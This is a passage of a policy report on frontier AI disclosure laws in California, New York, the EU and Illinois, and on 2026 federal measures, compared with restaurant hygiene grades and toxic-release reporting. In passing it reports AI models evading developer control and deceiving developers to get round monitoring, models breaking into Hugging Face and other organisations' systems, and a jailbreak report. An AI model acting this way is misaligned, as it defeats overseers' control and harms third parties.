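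Critics accept the reasoning but doubt that California has carried out the second half of it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. If ARI is right, most of the evidence SB 53 produces will be companies' statements about themselves. That is better than nothing, but a legislature that planned to base its next law on those statements would need to know how reliable they are.

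The approach also depends on having time to learn. Disclosure works well against a danger that grows gradually and with warning signs, but much less well if the first serious incident is a catastrophe.

### Restaurants and factories

Both arguments depend on companies changing their behavior when they have to disclose information. Economists have studied this effect in other industries, and the most famous example is the letter grade for hygiene that restaurants post in their windows.

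In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Los Angeles County already inspected restaurants but did not make them show customers the results. From January 1998 it gave each restaurant a grade card after its next inspection, with an A for 90 or more points out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card immediately. Others took months to adopt the rule, and restaurants there could choose whether to display the card until then.

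Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Where restaurants had to display hygiene grade cards, inspection scores rose by 5.3%, after allowing for changes in how inspectors scored. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7% for A-grade restaurants and 0.7% for B-grade restaurants, and fell by 1% for C-grade restaurants. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

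Scores also rose by 3.9% where display was voluntary, nearly as much as where it was compulsory. Defenders of voluntary commitments could fairly cite this result. But Jin and Leslie warn that restaurants may have been preparing for the compulsory rule, and even the voluntary cards came from compulsory county inspections. Jin and Leslie later found, in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene* (2009), that belonging to a chain encouraged cleanliness, but that the cards still brought a significant further improvement.

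The 20% figure has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that a very large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the cards came in, so illness would have fallen anyway as the outbreak ended. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found almost the same apparent effect. In their reply, Jin and Leslie defended their comparison with the rest of California, but conceded that the fall was not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. Ho and colleagues note that even the better methods could miss a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital cases.

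Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue, so those results stand. But the hospital figures were also the original paper's main evidence that kitchens had become cleaner and that inspectors had not simply become more generous. Without them, we still know that customers responded to the cards and that scores went up, but we are less sure that kitchens became cleaner. According to the Transparency Policy Project, Ho's earlier research found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent inspectors in New York.

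Factories are a closer comparison, since their pollution mostly harms neighbours, not customers. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress required American factories to report the amounts they released of more than 300 toxic chemicals, in a public list called the Toxics Release Inventory. The reporting rule set no limit on the releases, and companies could estimate the amounts themselves.

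The government published the first figures on chemical releases in 1989. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that the companies included lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day of publication. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Reported releases of the chemicals covered from the start fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999.

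The share prices are good evidence that investors learned something. The fall in reported releases is harder to interpret, because the rule took effect nationwide at once and other pollution laws were also getting stricter. Some of the reported fall may also not have happened. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared company reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the readings did not always show the large reductions companies had reported.

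### The sceptics

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider examined compulsory disclosure in many fields, including loans, medical consent and consumer contracts. Ho and colleagues quote their verdict that it had been a "spectacular failure". For disclosure to work, legislators have to choose the right information, companies have to present it honestly and clearly, and people have to read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that this rarely happens. Most people do not read the documents, and legislators tend to respond to a failed disclosure by making it longer.

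Studies of simpler disclosures have also had mixed results. Ho and colleagues cite one in which report cards on nursing homes led patients to choose better homes, but only minimally. Another concluded that report cards on heart surgery did harm overall because they affected which patients hospitals took. A hospital can lower its death rate by avoiding the sickest patients. An AI company could similarly choose tests that its model is likely to pass.

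Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism is strongest where a disclosure depends on ordinary people reading it. Hardly any Astra users will read its system card, so a disclosure law that relied on them would probably fail. But a few specialists can read a document on everyone's behalf, as investors and journalists did with the factory figures. Brookings estimates that only five to eight companies fall under SB 53, so a small group of researchers can read everything that frontier developers publish.

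| | Restaurant grades | Toxic-release reports | Frontier AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures | County inspectors | The company | Mostly the developer, with some outside testers |
| Common scale | Score out of 100 | Pounds of each chemical | None |
| Main readers | Diners | Investors, journalists, neighbours | Researchers, journalists, governments, business customers |
| Who suffers the harm | Diners | Mostly neighbours | Often people who never used the model |

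Frontier AI resembles the factories more than the restaurants, but it lacks a common scale. Anyone could rank factories by the pounds of a chemical they released, and a plant that moved up the list was under pressure to explain why. If developers ran different tests on two AI models, the results don't allow that kind of ranking.

The restaurants and factories could also act on a bad result. A restaurant can clean its kitchen and still sell the same food, and many factories could cut a chemical without closing. Some problems with AI models can be fixed in a similar way. For instance, OpenAI closed the gap that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra before it released the model. Astra's skill at finding software flaws is a harder case, because the same skill makes the model valuable to programmers. A company that publishes such a result may add safeguards or restrict who can use the model, but it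 has much less reason to make the model worse at the task.

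## What the laws of California, New York and the European Union require

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage the most serious risks and what they found when they assessed a new model, but they choose the tests and decide whether to release the model. New York's RAISE Act repeats most of SB 53's wording. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers to test their most capable models and reduce the risks, but they report most of their findings to EU officials, not the public.

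### Which models and risks California covers

SB 53 was the first American law written specifically for frontier AI, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes its duties as ones of disclosure and transparency. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a fragment of a word) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore exceed the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ is just over 10²⁶. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) also counts the computing used for fine-tuning and other later training, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by training in stages.

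A company that has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory that belongs to a big company therefore counts as large. A fast-growing start-up can release a very powerful model under the lighter rules until the January after its annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

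The safety duties mostly concern catastrophic risk, which has a narrow definition. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must concern a single incident in which a frontier model materially helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
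- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information available elsewhere in much the same form, harm from lawful federal government activity, and falls in share value.

The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 does not cover a chatbot that harms many users one at a time, because no single incident is large enough. As worded, it also excludes a billion-dollar cyberattack in which criminals closely direct the model, because it covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Developers may test whether their models can help with such attacks anyway, but SB 53 does not clearly require them to report what they find.

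### A safety framework the company must obey

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside evaluators, and the protection of model weights from theft. The company must also explain how it reviews all this before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house, and how it manages the risk that a model will evade its oversight.

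The duty of large developers to follow their own frameworks is the strongest part of California's law. METR found nine companies whose frameworks stated conditions for holding back a release. A large developer that ignores such a condition now risks a fine in California, even though the law itself doesn't contain the condition.

That also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose a large frontier developer's framework commits it to finish its biology tests before every release. If it releases a model with those tests half done, it breaks the law. If the framework commits it only to "appropriate" biology testing, the same release would probably be legal.

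Larkfield could also change the framework. SB 53 would require it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but not to wait before acting on the change. However, the framework must describe how the company revises it, so a hurried amendment on Monday night might violate Larkfield's own procedure.

The legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that one earlier version of the bill would have required a safety protocol describing the company's testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, an annual independent audit. Legislators dropped the audit and replaced the protocol with a framework that describes the company's approach.

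### What a company publishes at release

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when or before it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A company below the revenue line can leave safety tests out of this report. It has to give only its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses, and any general restrictions on using the model.

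A large frontier developer must add summaries of four things:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- any other steps it took to follow its framework for that model.

A system card that contains this information counts as a transparency report. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra goes well beyond a summary, though a few paragraphs might be enough to comply. The statute encourages, but expressly does not require, companies to match the industry's best practice. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that it used none.

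Under SB 53, releasing a model means making it available to any third party for use, so a restricted launch to a few customers requires the report. Giving the model to METR or SecureBio for testing does not count as release, and neither does using it inside the company.

SB 53 lets companies redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not require any official to routinely check whether redactions are justified.

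The ban on false statements covers more than the required contents. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Larkfield would struggle to use that exemption if it wrote that Heron reliably refuses dangerous laboratory requests a week after an outside tester had shown the opposite.

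### No required test and no required level of safety

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk, which would be hard to do without some testing. But the law does not require any particular test or set a level of safety that a model must reach. The developer picks the tests, sets the thresholds and decides what happens when a model crosses one. It can release a model on the same day it publishes alarming test results, provided its own framework allows that.

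The legislators wrote that they intended "to create more transparency" and that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but they did not make due care a legal duty. The preamble also calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The statute falls short of this because it standardises the report's headings but lets each company choose its tests.

The binding framework partly addresses Matthews and Postlewaite's worry that a duty to publish results may discourage testing, because a large developer cannot use "we did not test" as an excuse if its framework commits it to testing. However, the developer can write a framework that commits it to very little.

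### What only the state receives

Large frontier developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies to the office in writing. Through these summaries and the framework's passages on internal use, SB 53 also covers models that are not available to the public.

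All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents to the same office. The statute lists four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

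Only the last can happen before anyone suffers harm. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports.

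California's public records law does not cover incident reports, internal-use summaries or whistleblowers' reports, so journalists cannot use that law to obtain them. The office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From January 1, 2027, it must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. Because so few companies fall under the reporting law, the office may have to leave out a good deal to keep them anonymous.

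### Whistleblowers and fines

Because these reports are secret, employees are a more important source of information. SB 53 bars every frontier developer from silencing or punishing staff who report certain dangers, but its main protection covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has broken SB 53. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to journalists.

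Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a breach of SB 53. Such breaches now include a large developer lying about following its framework, which largely closes the gap Anthropic had pointed out in existing protections.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and show the reports and responses to officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that speaking up probably contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

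Only large frontier developers can be fined under the law. They face civil penalties for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of their own frameworks. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A smaller frontier developer that publishes nothing breaks the law but faces no fine under it, although its employees can still sue over retaliation.

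### New York's faster clock and its register

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law much closer to California's. It now defines large developers by California's threshold of $500 million in revenue instead of by computation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Legislators also cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. The duties begin on January 1, 2027.

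New York's amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), uses California's definitions of a frontier model, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident. It also copies California's transparency report requirement and its rules on redactions and false statements. Like California, New York requires no particular test and sets no required level of safety.

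New York sets a shorter deadline than California for reporting critical safety incidents. A developer has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If Larkfield's engineers found convincing evidence of an incident at noon on Monday, March 1, 2027, the company would have to report it to New York by noon on Thursday and to California by March 16. A company that operates in both states will have to meet the shorter deadline. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

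New York also requires registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, contacts and main owners, but contains no safety information. For a private company, the main owners are everyone with a stake of 5% or more. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership or the listed details change. The state publishes the list of registered companies and charges them for the cost of administering the law. The fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is a small amount for a company of this size.

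Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026. A new office in the Department of Financial Services runs the portal. A week later, the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

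New York's new office has some powers that its Californian counterpart lacks. A company needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. The office can also write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting or publication requirements, which is close to the updating power that Anthropic wanted in SB 53. If federal rules on incident reporting are at least as strict, both states may accept compliance with those instead, but New York would still require a copy of each report.

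New York requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each of the ten matters, while California requires it to describe only how the company "approaches" them. New York's stricter wording might help its attorney general challenge a vague framework, but no court has yet interpreted that wording.

New York's law is weaker than California's on whistleblowers. The final act has no protections of its own for them, and it dropped the third-party audits proposed in earlier drafts, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. Like California, New York exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law.

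### Europe requires tests but little publication

The EU AI Act regulates many kinds of AI, from chatbots to medical devices. Its strictest rules for developers of general-purpose models apply to models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, or if the European Commission designates it. The trillion-parameter model described earlier would cross the EU threshold after training on 1.7 trillion tokens. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that threshold, according to BAUER GROUP's *Systemic Risk*, a compliance guide. According to the Commission's guidance on AI agents, a model's autonomy or ability to use tools can be decisive in designating it.

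European Union law sets no revenue threshold. Its category of systemic risk is much broader than catastrophic risk and includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale, with no minimum number of deaths.

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, the developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
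- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

According to *Recital 114*, one of the Act's explanatory passages, developers should carry out the evaluations particularly before they first put a model on the market, and may use their own staff or independent testers.

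If Larkfield planned to sell Heron in Europe, it would therefore have a legal duty to evaluate the model properly and to deal with the problem the outside tester found. Neither California nor New York imposes such a duty. The European duty is open-ended, however, because Article 55 does not specify how much risk may remain. To show that Larkfield had done too little, the AI Office would have to argue about what the state of the art was and what safeguards would have been adequate.

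The public sees much less, because the information the AI Office obtains under Article 55 is confidential. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance site, lists four duties that apply to all general-purpose models: technical documentation, instructions for businesses that build on the model, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training data. Only the summary has to describe the model to the public, and it doesn't cover safety test results.

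Article 55 is short, and most of the practical detail is in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. In its Transparency chapter, *Commitments by Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, signers promise to keep documentation on each model up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. Under the Safety and Security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, signers adopt a safety framework and write a Safety and Security Model Report for each model, which sets out their evaluations, their safeguards and their reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents without "undue delay", and the chapter sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of incident.

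Signers send the model report to the AI Office, normally by the time the model reaches the market. They have to publish a summarised version only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. EU officials can therefore receive a fuller account than the public gets in California, but the European public may learn more about a new model from the report that California requires than from anything the AI Act makes public.

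A company that does not sign the code must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. Signers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but the law does not presume that they comply. The recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) describe such codes as having "limited legal effect".

### When Europe could start to enforce its rules

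The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Companies have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.

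The power to restrict a model is not release approval, because a developer can launch without waiting for the Commission's permission.

The 2026 Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, did not change these dates. The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before enforcement began, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed a large part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The "high-risk" category is based on how people use a system rather than how capable the underlying model is. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported on July 31 that the Commission would start enforcing the model rules as planned.

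The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, and asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, describes the requests as a clear change from the cooperative first year. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

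When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the EU learned of it from a company blog post, which gave its AI Office reason to want its own sources of information. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained about this and urged the office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

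### Who must disclose what

In the table, "large" means a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million. The fines in California and New York apply only to large developers, even where smaller ones have the same duty. The New York provisions take effect on January 1, 2027.

| Law | Who | What | To whom | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large | Safety framework | Public | Reviewed yearly; material changes within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
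| SB 53 | All frontier developers | Basic transparency report | Public | At or before release | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53 | Large | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and results | Public | At or before release | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53 | Large | Summaries of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on the company's own reasonable schedule | $1 million per violation |
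| SB 53 | All frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority if harm is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if harm is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | Safety framework and transparency report | Public | As in SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| RAISE Act | Large | Summaries of risks from internal use | State AI office | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule | $1 million, then $3 million |
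| RAISE Act | All frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | State AI office; an appropriate authority if harm is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if harm is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million |
| RAISE Act | Large | Ownership and contact details | State AI office, which publishes a list of companies | Every two years, or when details change | $1,000 a day |
| EU AI Act | All general-purpose model developers | Summary of training data | Public | When the model goes on the market | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
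| EU AI Act | All general-purpose model developers | Technical documentation | AI Office | On request | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk | Evaluations, risks and safeguards, in a model report if they signed the code | AI Office | For signers, normally by the time the model goes on the market | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
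| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

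## The case that disclosure is not enough

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the highest danger level in its own framework, and released the model the same day. The framework allowed this because OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI may well have been right, but a disclosure law gives no one outside the company the power to overrule that judgment.

### When an honest report changes nothing

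The threat of bad publicity may not be enough to prevent a dangerous release, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose Larkfield is worth $50 billion and would make an extra $500 million by launching Heron on Tuesday instead of fixing the biology gap first. Suppose also that the gap creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic that does $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage, which is the chance multiplied by the amount, is $2 billion, or four times the extra profit. But Larkfield can lose only its $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million, and launching still leaves it $450 million ahead on average.

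Publishing these figures would not change them. The threat of lawsuits would not help much either, because a bankrupt company cannot pay $2 trillion. Real odds are much harder to estimate, and managers may care about an epidemic for reasons other than money. Still, the example helps explain why people who worry about catastrophes tend to want rules that apply before release.

The developer also marks its own work, and a truthful account of weak tests is legal under SB 53.

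A report at release can also come too late. The Claude models that entered other organisations' systems did so from test environments, with no customer involved. The officials who receive California's internal-use summaries cannot order a company to stop.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, made this case to Senate leaders in September, after a summer of incidents that included the attack on Hugging Face. They argued that transparency "will continue to fall short" unless the federal government sets binding standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for more testing, both before a company uses a model internally and before it sells one.

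### Auditors who check the company's word

The mildest remedy is to have an outsider check the company's claims. Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. Most of the law resembles those of California and New York and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law requires an audit every year and has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the audit report. The Joint Commitment, by contrast, lets companies keep their auditors' findings private.

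According to Dougherty (2026), Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states with frontier AI laws account for about 40% of the American AI market. A developer is unlikely to give up Illinois customers to avoid an audit, so the requirement could affect the whole country.

The auditors will check whether a company has complied with its own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. If Larkfield's framework promises only "appropriate" biology testing, an auditor may have nothing to object to. An annual audit could also easily describe a model that customers no longer use. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 in less than five months of 2026.

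How auditors are chosen and paid also matters. The Indian state of Gujarat required factories to have their pollution audited but let them choose and pay the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment that changed this for a random group of factories. The researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund, re-checked some of their readings and later rewarded accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions.

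A smokestack's emissions are easier to measure than a model's ability to help with a weapon, but in both cases an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to please the company that awards it. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would not remove this incentive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The Gujarat findings suggest that a law should also stop companies from choosing their auditors.

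### A legal duty to take care

If Larkfield follows a weak framework, an auditor can only confirm that it did. Under a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others, a court could decide that the framework itself was not good enough.

California's legislature passed a bill of this kind, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to assess the risks and put reasonable safeguards in place before release, with outside auditors checking their work. They would also have had to be able to shut a model down completely. They could not have released or used a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). A new state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, would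 have overseen developers.

SB 1047 did not require permission to release a model. Larkfield would have made its own decision about Heron, knowing that the attorney general could challenge it in court. With an outside tester's warning on file, Larkfield would have struggled to argue that launching on Tuesday was reasonable. Skipping the test would also have been risky, because a court could treat a failure to test as carelessness.

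But nobody knows in advance what a court will consider reasonable. Judges often look at what other careful companies do, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and their methods change every few months. A cautious developer might delay a safe model because of this uncertainty, while a reckless one might bet that no court would act in time.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on better evidence.

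Newsom's objection about size is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later and which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But a crude threshold does less harm in a disclosure law, because a company covered unnecessarily has to write some documents, whereas SB 1047 might have made it hold back a product. His concern about evidence is more consistent with SB 53, which is meant to produce some.

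After the veto, state legislators shifted their attention from liability to transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In September 2026, Senate negotiators revived the duty of care in a draft bill that combined it with a power to block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

A duty of care enforced only through damages also has the bankruptcy problem from the Larkfield example. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposed federal framework, still treats liability for severe harm as what would give a developer's other obligations consequences. But it criticises the proposal for stating liability as a single principle, without a standard that courts could apply.

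### June 2026: approval without a law

A regulator with the power to stop a release could act before any damage occurred. No US law creates such a regulator, but in June 2026 the federal government held back models from two companies.

The Trump administration had dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months, and had mostly tried to override state safety laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change in its position to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks.

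In early June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It instructed a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). A leaked earlier draft had set the period at 90 days, according to a commentary quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. The order also created a clearinghouse for companies and the government to share information about software flaws.

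The order describes the framework as voluntary and disclaims any mandatory licensing. Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing anyway without authority from an existing law or a new one passed by Congress, and expected courts to quickly block any attempt.

The Commerce Department then turned to existing export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. It used them to ban foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). According to Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), Anthropic had to take both models off the market on June 12. They returned on July 1.

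A report from Amazon about a jailbreak had apparently prompted the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision because it was based on neither formal testing nor an agreed threshold of danger. Because the administration already had a poor relationship with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether it was acting on a safety concern or punishing a company it disliked.

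Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. In early November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it. The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run, so it does little about the leading Chinese ones. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy on two Chinese models: "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen."

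Many observers think this is effectively licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" on the day OpenAI confirmed its limited release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion from the other side of politics, and an October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, used similar words in its title. In its defence, the administration points to the text of the order, which requires nothing.

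The text matters less than what a company can expect if it refuses. After June 12, a developer that released a model over the government's objection risked losing it overnight, so the government's requests were hard to refuse. Companies faced the restrictions of a licensing system without the published standard, decision deadline and way to appeal that such a system normally has.

### What three bills would let the government block

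By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three proposals that would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with four co-sponsors, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It grew out of a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, the Great American AI Act. According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, as California does, but sorts developers by how much they and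 their affiliates spent on AI development over three years. A company that spends heavily before it earns anything can escape the stricter rules under SB 53, but would not escape those in the FRONTIER Act.

The July version of the bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains. Trahan's revised version dropped that approach, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to it. Private verification organisations would evaluate the models. The revised bill has no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator could stop a dangerous model but could not set a minimum level of safety for all models.

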